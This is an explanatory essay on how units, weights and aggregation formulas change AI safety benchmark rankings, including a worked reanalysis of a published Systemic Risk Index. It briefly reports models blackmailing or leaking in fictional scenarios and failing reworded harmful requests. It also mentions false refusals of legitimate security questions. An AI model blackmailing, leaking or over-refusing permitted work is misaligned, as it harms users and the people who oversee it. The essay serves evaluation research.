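Comparisons can depend as much on the scoring formula as on the test. Ren and colleagues used two measures of how well models' stated confidence matched their accuracy on the same questions. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, while calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score also improves when a model answers more questions correctly, so it is a misleading way to compare the calibration of different models.

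The effect of rescaling on such a correlation depends on its type. A Pearson correlation, which measures how close the points on a chart are to a straight line, does not change with the unit or zero of either variable, because its formula subtracts each variable's mean and divides by its standard deviation. A rank (Spearman) correlation applies the same formula to the models' ranks, so it does not change under any increasing transformation.

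Suppose four models have training compute of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units and safety scores of 60, 70, 80 and 90. The Pearson correlation between compute and safety score is 0.82 with raw compute and 1 with the logarithm of compute, while the rank correlation is 1 in both cases.

The last step of Ren and colleagues' method uses ranks, so it makes no difference whether a safety benchmark reports percentages or their logarithms. The capability score is less robust because, although the z-scores remove each benchmark's unit and zero, taking the logarithm of one benchmark's results could still change the weights and the order of the models. Both kinds of correlation can change if the list of models changes.

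Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, measuring capability as the average score on two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. This average correlated at 0.60 with success on simulated retail tasks but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, so more knowledgeable models tended to misbehave more in those scenarios. With 40 models, the second correlation weakened to −0.16. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks rose from 0.08 with 21 models to 0.34 with 41. Both changes are within the statistical uncertainty.

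On R-Judge, the correlation with MMLU was 0.71 for balanced accuracy and 0.16 for the share of safe records recognised. A benchmark's correlation with capability therefore depends on the metric. Ren and colleagues' advice that benchmark builders report this correlation is still useful, as long as the builders also name the models and the metric.

When scores on a safety benchmark correlate highly with model capability, a good result is weak evidence of any safety work beyond making the model more capable. The benchmark may still measure safety, since understanding a request better may make a model safer.

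### Safer than expected for its size

One way to credit that work is to ask whether a model is safer than others of its size. The answer can depend on how size is expressed. Suppose models with 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion parameters have safety scores of 50, 60 and 90. We draw a straight line between the smallest and largest models and read off the expected score for the middle one.

| How size enters | Expected score | Actual score | Verdict |
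|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 50 + 40 × 9/99 = 53.6 | 60 | Safer than expected |
| Logarithm of parameters | 50 + 40 × 1/2 = 70 | 60 | Less safe than expected |

Counting parameters in millions instead of billions would not change the first row, and changing the base of the logarithm would not change the second. The choice between the rows is partly empirical, because an evaluator can test more models and see which line predicts their scores better. But with only a few models, both lines may fit about equally well.

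When Wang and colleagues adjust for capability, they avoid this choice by first replacing all values with ranks. Applied to size, this method would give the same result for parameter counts and their logarithms, but a model's expected score would then depend on which other models are on the list. The third of the three models above ranks in the middle by size. If eight more models with between 1 and 10 billion parameters were added, it would be the second largest of eleven, and its expected score would be much higher.

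"Number of parameters" is ambiguous because many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token. Qwen3-235B-A22B, one of the models in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study, has 235 billion parameters in total, of which 22 billion are active. On the logarithmic line above, the expected score is about 97 for 235 billion parameters and 77 for 22 billion, so a score of 85 would be below the expected score if all parameters are counted but above it if only active ones are.

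The ratio of total to active parameters differs from model to model, so switching from one count to the other is not a rescaling. Llama-3.1-70B uses all of its 70 billion parameters for every token, so it has fewer total parameters than the Qwen model but more active ones. Switching can therefore change even a rank correlation between size and safety.

Recent results do not show a consistent effect of size. These are Wang and colleagues' AgentHarm scores, where 1 is safest.

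| Family | Smaller models | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 8B: 0.89 | 70B: 0.78 |
| GPT-4.1 | nano: 0.42, mini: 0.51 | GPT-4.1: 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | mini: 0.31 | GPT-4o: 0.47 |
| Amazon Nova | Lite: 0.76 | Pro: 0.75 |

The larger model is safer in the two OpenAI families, less safe in the Llama family and about the same in the Amazon family. Llama-3.3-70B scores 0.39, half the score of Llama-3.1-70B, which has the same number of parameters.

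AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a small model can score well because it is incompetent. That may be why Llama-3.1-8B ranks first. A low completion rate is reassuring for now whatever its cause, but a model that tries and fails may succeed once someone gives it better tools. Evaluators who want to compare models of different sizes should therefore report refusals and failed attempts separately.

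A model's developer seems to matter more to its safety scores than its capability does. Wang and colleagues measured the correlations between capability and safety within each of the six developers that had at least four models. These correlations differed in sign and averaged −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.26 for resisting jailbreaks. After they adjusted for capability, differences between developers accounted for about a third of the variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks and more than half of the variation in resisting jailbreaks. These figures are based on few models per developer. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews 40 benchmarks and mentions preliminary evidence from several of them that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own.

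### A risk index and a risk frontier

An evaluator can combine safety and capability into a measure of risk instead of adjusting safety for capability. Concordia AI does this with the Risk Index on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks models from 15 developers. Over a year, the index's highest value rose by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control.

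Concordia AI's 2025 announcement of these results refers to a Capability Score and a Safety Score but contains no formula for the Risk Index. The choice of formula can change which model ranks as riskier. Suppose model P scores 80 for capability and 80 for safety, and model Q scores 50 and 60. If risk is capability multiplied by the shortfall in safety (100 minus the safety score), Q is riskier, with 50 × 40 = 2,000 against P's 80 × 20 = 1,600. If risk is the average of capability and the shortfall, P is riskier, with 50 against Q's 45.

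Percentage changes are meaningful only on a ratio scale, which has a true zero. On other scales, moving the zero can reverse a comparison between two domains. Suppose the cyber index rose from 60 to 78.6 (31%) and the loss-of-control index from 20 to 30 (50%). If the zero on both scales were 30 points lower, the cyber index would have risen from 90 to 108.6 (20.7%) and the loss-of-control index from 50 to 60 (20%), so cyber risk would seem to have grown faster.

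Even test scores with an obvious zero can give conflicting percentages. Concordia AI reports how the best scores on three cyber benchmarks changed over the year.

| Benchmark | Best score | Rise in score | Fall in distance from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber (knowledge) | 68.9 to 88.0 | 28% | 61% |
| CyberSecEval2 (exploiting vulnerabilities) | 55.4 to 91.7 | 66% | 81% |
| CyBench (hacking challenges) | 25.0 to 40.0 | 60% | 20% |

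Progress on CyBench looks more than twice as fast as on WMDP-Cyber in one column and a third as fast in the other.

Concordia AI's other summary, the Risk Pareto Frontier, does not have this problem. A model is on the frontier if no other model has both a higher Capability Score and a lower Safety Score. Only the models' order on each score matters, so any increasing transformation of either score leaves the same models on the frontier. Such rescaling can change the 31%, but not Concordia AI's finding that most models on the frontier are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

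The frontier does this by not ranking two models when one is more capable and the other is less safe. If P and Q are the only models, both are on it, because P is more capable and Q is less safe. The most capable model is always on the frontier, even with a safety score of 99, and so is the least safe one, even if it can do almost nothing. Adding a new model with a capability score of 90 and a safety score of 50 would remove both P and Q from the frontier, although neither would have become less dangerous.

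The protection also covers only the two final scores. If a score averages several benchmarks, renormalising or reweighting one of them can change the order of the models on that axis, and therefore the frontier.

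## How does a published risk index behave under these tests?

Emmerson and colleagues explain how they calculate EuroSafeAI's Systemic Risk Index (September 2026) and print each provider's score on each test, so readers can recalculate it, which they can't do with Concordia AI's Risk Index.

The index covers 18 models from nine providers. It draws 1,188 test items from its 19 benchmarks and sorts them into four risks from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) harm, cyber offence, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer.

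Each model answers every item in several versions. The score is based on four kinds of rewording, such as a paraphrase or a follow-up asking whether the model is sure, and on a scenario that places the same request in an invented workplace, with documents and a conversation history. The original wording is excluded because it may have been in the model's training data. The dashboard's users choose whether an item's score is the average over these versions or the lowest. These are the printed scores for the lowest, or worst-case, setting.

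| Provider | CBRN | Cyber | Loss of control | Manipulation | Total | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 85.7 | 73.3 | 75.4 | 59.8 | 73.5 | B+ |
| OpenAI | 82.4 | 67.9 | 64.4 | 55.4 | 67.5 | B |
| xAI | 65.4 | 71.2 | 60.2 | 41.4 | 59.6 | C+ |
| Z.ai | 62.8 | 61.1 | 65.0 | 48.1 | 59.3 | C+ |
| Google | 60.9 | 52.3 | 52.9 | 37.4 | 50.9 | C |
| Alibaba | 53.6 | 47.8 | 52.9 | 39.1 | 48.3 | C |
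| Meta | 37.5 | 34.3 | 32.5 | 31.3 | 33.9 | D+ |
| DeepSeek | 29.2 | 23.5 | 38.8 | 35.0 | 31.6 | D |
| Mistral | 9.4 | 10.2 | 25.2 | 26.7 | 17.9 | F+ |

The totals are plain averages of the four category scores, and each category score is a plain average of its graded tests. The paper doesn't combine the scores in other ways. The recalculations here are new and use its printed figures, so rounding may affect the last digit.

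### xAI against Z.ai

xAI is third and Z.ai fourth, 0.3 points apart. Other common ways of combining the same results often put Z.ai ahead.

| Method | xAI | Z.ai | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the categories (published) | 59.6 | 59.3 | xAI |
| Geometric mean of the categories | 58.4 | 58.9 | Z.ai |
| Geometric mean of the shortfalls from 100 (lower is safer) | 39.0 | 40.3 | xAI |
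| Min-max over the nine providers, then the mean | 0.710 | 0.736 | Z.ai |
| Average rank among the nine (lower is safer) | 3.25 | 3.25 | neither |
| Worst category only | 41.4 | 48.1 | Z.ai |
| Mean of all graded tests, ignoring categories | 50.6 | 53.1 | Z.ai |

Changing the unit of each category separately doesn't affect a ranking by geometric mean. The geometric mean puts xAI at a disadvantage because its manipulation score is low, but taking the geometric mean of the shortfalls from 100 favours xAI because its shortfall on cyber offence is small. Min-max normalisation favours Z.ai because the providers' scores span 33.1 points on manipulation and 76.3 on CBRN, so a point on manipulation counts 2.3 times as much as a point on CBRN. The two providers tie when compared by rank, since each beats the other in two categories.

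The last row shows how much the grouping of tests matters. The CBRN score uses two graded tests, cyber offence uses three, loss of control uses one and manipulation uses eleven. The single loss-of-control test, a set of forced-choice questions about power and survival, therefore makes up 25% of the total, while each manipulation test makes up 2.3%. If every test counted equally, manipulation would make up 65% of the total.

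Some of the eleven tests overlap. Two use the same human-rights scenarios, one with rights from the Universal Declaration and the other with rights from the European Convention. Counting them as one test would shrink xAI's lead from 0.3 points to 0.13. Grouping does limit the effect of duplicates, because entering a manipulation test twice cannot raise the total weight of manipulation.

Stretching the manipulation scale by 18% would also remove xAI's lead. xAI is 7.9 points ahead on the first three categories together and 6.7 points behind on manipulation, so the gaps cancel if each manipulation point counts 7.9/6.7 = 1.18 times as much. Raising manipulation's weight from 25% to about 28% would have the same effect.

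An index builder could have a reason to stretch the manipulation scale even though it already runs from 0 to 100. No provider scores above 60 on it, and on one of its tests, which compares how models rate democratic and autocratic leaders, all nine score between 40 and 48. If the builder set full marks at 84 instead of 100 because no model comes near a perfect score, Z.ai would come out ahead.

Sampling error alone could explain a gap of 0.3. If each category had a quarter of the 1,188 items and every item counted as a pass or a fail, one model's total would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, and an uneven split would make it larger. The letter grades, which give both providers a C+, describe this pair better than their ranks do.

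### What the choice of formula can't change

Anthropic has the highest score in all four categories, so it ranks first under every method in the table. It would also rank first under any other formula that rises with each category score, whatever the units and weights.

The same reasoning fixes the order of 31 of the 36 pairs formed by the nine providers, because in each of those 31 one provider scores at least as high as the other in every category and higher in at least one. The order can change only for the other five pairs: OpenAI and xAI, OpenAI and Z.ai, xAI and Z.ai, Google and Alibaba, and Meta and DeepSeek. Of these, only xAI and Z.ai change places under the geometric mean of the scores or under min-max normalisation.

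Anthropic's grade is less robust than its rank. The published grades are consistent with fifteen equal bands of 6.67 points, so a B+ starts at 73.3. The arithmetic mean of Anthropic's scores is just above that threshold, but the geometric mean is 73.0, which would be a B.

The guarantee also takes the category scores as given. Anthropic leads the CBRN category because it scores 77.0 on SOSBench, where Google scores 24.6. On HarmBench, the category's other test, Anthropic comes fifth with 94.4, behind Google's 97.2. The dashboard also shows how often models answer legitimate security questions, but leaves this test of false refusals out of the grade because it doesn't measure the risk of cyberattacks. Anthropic scores 54.6 on it and xAI 76.9. If it counted as a fourth part of cyber offence, xAI would lead that category with 72.6 against Anthropic's 68.6. Anthropic would still be first overall,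 but no longer under every possible set of weights.

Leaving the test out makes sense for an index of risk, but the cyber offence score, like the strictness composite discussed earlier, then gives no credit for telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

A geometric mean of the individual tests would be a poor replacement for the published formula, because a single score near zero can sharply lower a whole category. In one manipulation test, the model answers human-rights questions twice, once told to defend individual liberty and once told to defend state authority, and loses marks if the answers differ. xAI scores 0.2 on this test. Its scores on the other ten manipulation tests have a geometric mean of about 40, and including this one lowers the mean to 25. Mistral would get 0 for the whole CBRN category because it scores 0.0 on SOSBench.

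### Average or worst case

Switching from the average to the worst case changes comparisons between models and lowers every model's score, by between 14.8 points (Claude Sonnet 5) and 36.6 points (Llama 3.1 8B).

| Model | Rewordings | Scenarios | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.5 | 66.2 | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 80.3 | 64.3 | 72.3 | 49.3 |

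The three models have nearly the same average score, but Llama's worst-case score is about 14 points lower than the others'. It must fail at least one version of many items that it otherwise handles well. The worst-case score is probably more relevant to misuse, since someone who wants harmful help can try several wordings.

The average implicitly gives the scenarios as much weight as all four kinds of rewording combined. If the scenarios and each kind of rewording counted for a fifth, the three models would score 72.5, 76.1 and 77.1, and the tie would disappear.

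The worst-case score depends on how many versions of each item the testers write. If a model passes each version with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it passes all five versions 59% of the time. With the same 90% chance on each version, it would pass all ten versions of a longer test only 35% of the time. Adding a new version can lower the score but never raise it, though an exact copy would change nothing if the model answered it the same way. Worst-case scores from two editions of the index with different numbers of versions would therefore not be comparable.

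A faulty rewording also distorts the score more there, because a single low result decides the item. Emmerson and colleagues had a human rater compare 96 rewritten items with the originals, and the rater judged that 83% still tested the same harm. For manipulation, the category that lowers xAI's score towards Z.ai's, the figure was 67%, based on only 24 items.

The dashboard's own switch between average and worst-case views can reverse the order of Z.ai and xAI. Averaging the results shown for each provider's two models gives Z.ai 81.3 and xAI 79.4 in the average view, but Z.ai 59.7 and xAI 60.6 in the worst-case view.

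### The capability slider

A second control lets users take a model's capability into account. It combines the safety score s with a capability score c:

score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

At w = 0 the result is the safety score alone. At w = 1 it is 100 − c, so the least capable model ranks first regardless of its safety score. Anthropic's first place is therefore guaranteed only at w = 0.

The capability score comes from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The index combines eleven weighted components in version 4.3, and the company revises it often. In June 2026, version 4.1 shifted the index towards agentic tasks (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 4.2, announced on 4 September, added two harder tests, dropped a science test on which leading models scored above 90%, and doubled the weight of private test sets to 40% (Artificial Analysis, 2026).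 Version 4.3 followed within days, with harder programming tasks and a new test of business workflows.

The first column of figures below comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch announcement, and the second from Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 | −12.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 51 | −12.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 50 | −12.1 |
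| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 | −8.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 | −13.9 |

GPT-6 Astra isn't among the 18 models in the Systemic Risk Index, but suppose it had a safety score of 70. With w = 0.5 and its capability score rounded to 61, the slider gives √(70 × 39) = 52.2 under the old version. Under the new one it gives √(70 × 47) = 57.4. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which is in the index with a worst-case score of 65.35, the result rises from 50.5 to 58.9, enough to raise a C to a C+. Both results rise without either model becoming safer, because harder capability tests lower c and the formula counts a lower c as a reduction in risk.

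Artificial Analysis changed the tests as well as the numbers in this revision, so it is not a rescaling. Astra moved from below Opus 5 to above it. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol grew from 0.3 points to 6, partly because the new mix of tests suits it. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Astra is about 90 rating points ahead of Sol on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects that was introduced in version 4.2 and carries 15% of the weight in version 4.3. Astra is about 45 points behind Sol on GDPval-AA, an older test of professional tasks that carries 10%.

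Adding a constant to every capability score would be enough to reverse a ranking, even with the same tests. The example uses two invented models and w = 0.5.

| | Model P | Model Q | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score | 80 | 60 | |
| Capability score | 60 | 45 | |
| Result | √(80 × 40) = 56.6 | √(60 × 55) = 57.4 | Q |
| Result if both capability scores are 10 points lower | √(80 × 50) = 63.2 | √(60 × 65) = 62.4 | P |

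P's safety score is 1.33 times Q's. Before the shift, Q's distance from 100 on capability is 1.38 times P's, which is enough to outweigh the difference in safety scores. After the shift, it is only 1.3 times P's, which is not enough. The order reverses when both capability scores have fallen by 5 points.

Like other geometric means, the formula passes the unit test if we count 100 − c as the component. The 100 is a problem because it is the top of the current test set, not a limit on what AI can do. Subtracting a multiple of c from s would avoid the problem with shifts, but the builder would have to say how many safety points one capability point is worth. The builder would have to recalibrate either formula to handle new tests.

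The formula also rates unsafe models too favourably when they are not very capable. With w = 0.5, a model with a safety score of 99 and a capability score of 60 gets 62.9, while one with scores of 50 and 20 gets 63.2 and so ranks as safer. If risk is capability multiplied by the shortfall in safety, the first model's risk is 60 × 1 = 60 and the second's is 20 × 50 = 1,000. The slider averages safety scores, so cutting failures from 50% to 1% only roughly doubles s.

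Emmerson and colleagues warn that external capability estimates can change after their evaluation, and they cite version 4.3. Citing the version is good practice because Artificial Analysis described versions 4.2 and 4.3 as interim steps towards a fifth. Anyone comparing slider results from different months would have to use the same version.

### Varying every choice at once

Trying one alternative at a time soon becomes impractical. Three normalisations, three formulas, two treatments of rewordings and two versions of the capability index make 36 combinations, even with the weights fixed. The standard tool for this in the field of composite indicators, which the OECD handbook covers, is Monte Carlo simulation, which recalculates a result many times with randomly drawn inputs. The same method could be applied to a safety score.

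1. List every choice that a reasonable builder could have made differently, including units, normalisation limits, reference models, weights, formulas and versions of outside data. Write down a defensible range or set of options for each.
2. Draw one option for every choice at random, recalculate all the scores, and convert any thresholds that depend on them.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. With 10,000 draws, a share near 50% has a standard error of half a percentage point.
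4. For every pair of models, report how often their order differs from the published one. For every grade or threshold, report how often a model changes sides.
5. Repeat the exercise with one choice held fixed at a time, to find out which of them causes the reversals.

Sampling error in the test results belongs in a separate run from uncertainty about which weights are right, because more testing reduces only the sampling error.

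If only the weights vary, the Systemic Risk Index is simple enough for an exact answer. Let dᵢ be the first provider's lead over the second in category i, and treat all sets of four weights that add up to 1 as equally likely. If the four leads are all different, the first provider is ahead in this share of cases:

sum, over the categories where dᵢ > 0, of dᵢ³ / Πⱼ≠ᵢ(dᵢ − dⱼ)

xAI's leads over Z.ai are 2.6, 10.1, −4.8 and −6.7. The two positive leads contribute −0.034 and 0.549, for a total of 0.515.

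| Pair, published leader first | Share of weightings that keep the order |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Z.ai | over 99.9% |
| OpenAI, xAI | 98.6% |
| Google, Alibaba | 94.8% |
| Meta, DeepSeek | 72.7% |
| xAI, Z.ai | 51.5% |
| The other 31 pairs | 100% |

This is more informative than the ranking alone. OpenAI's second place is nearly as firm as Anthropic's first, while the order of xAI and Z.ai is close to 50/50. Varying the categories' units as well would add nothing, because changing a category's unit has the same effect as changing its weight.

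The shares depend on the range of weights tested and are not probabilities that a provider is safer. This range is wide and includes cases where one category has 90% of the weight. If the other three categories share the remaining weight equally, cyber offence would need 78% of the total for xAI to overtake OpenAI. Few index builders would defend that weighting, so a narrower range would make OpenAI's lead look even firmer.

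*EmbodiedGovBench* recommends a lighter version of the procedure, in which evaluators report rankings under at least three sets of weights and flag any reversals. This takes little work, but three sets can miss a reversal between two companies with close scores. For example, xAI would lead Z.ai under all three of these sets: equal weights, extra weight on CBRN, and extra weight on cyber offence.

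Changing the weights in an environmental index can move countries far up or down its ranking. *Composite environmental indices* (Stevens et al., 2023) describes a study by Pinar of the Environmental Performance Index, which ranks 180 countries. Under alternative weights, 67 countries would have moved by at least 30 places and 37 by at least 50. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre analysed the 2014 edition and also found that several countries' results varied significantly with the weights and the formula.

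Randomizing the weights doesn't test whether an index contains the right components. Stevens et al. compared ten environmental indices and found a clear pattern by subject but not by weighting method. Germany and New Zealand did well on indices that included human health or policy, while Niger and Mongolia did well on indices of the environment alone. A simulation could vary the Systemic Risk Index's weight on loss of control, but it couldn't show whether one set of forced-choice questions adequately measures that risk.

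### The case for letting readers choose

Emmerson and colleagues argue that companies choose benchmarks and aggregation rules internally when they report on their own models, and that most public leaderboards show a final score without the evidence behind it. They don't claim to have found the right formula, but an adjustable dashboard lets readers see the choices behind the index, try others, and learn which of their conclusions depend on them. Because the grades are absolute, readers can interpret one model's score without looking at the others, so the index passes the test of independence from other models. The code, data and results are public, so critics can change which benchmarks are assigned to which risks and rerun everything.

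The evidence that this works for ordinary readers is limited. It comes from the survey described earlier, which used a convenience sample of 21 people. These figures show how many respondents rated each statement 4 or 5 out of 5.

| Statement | Participants out of 21 |
|---|---|
| I can tell whether the result shown is a worst case or an average | 17 |
| I understand how changing capability weights affects the ranking | 16 |
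| The dashboard encourages me to check other reasonable settings | 15 |
| I understand how worst case or average can change a provider's ranking | 14 |
| The dashboard makes clear that one score can't show an organisation is safe | 12 |
| I understand what the score does not represent | 10 |

Recognising a setting was easier than knowing how it affects the ranking, and understanding the score's limits was hardest. The study didn't test whether anyone could predict the effect of moving a control.

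Controls also let a company's press office pick the setting that flatters its model and truthfully say that the figure comes from an independent index. Readers can test only the choices that have a control. The paper describes the capability slider and switches for average or worst case and for providers or models. It mentions no control for the weights of the four categories or the formula that combines them, which determine which of xAI and Z.ai ranks higher. Someone who knows Python can change these in the public code, but most of the journalists and policy analysts the dashboard is meant for won't. A note beside the two scores saying that their order reverses in nearly half of all weightings would be more useful to them than another slider.
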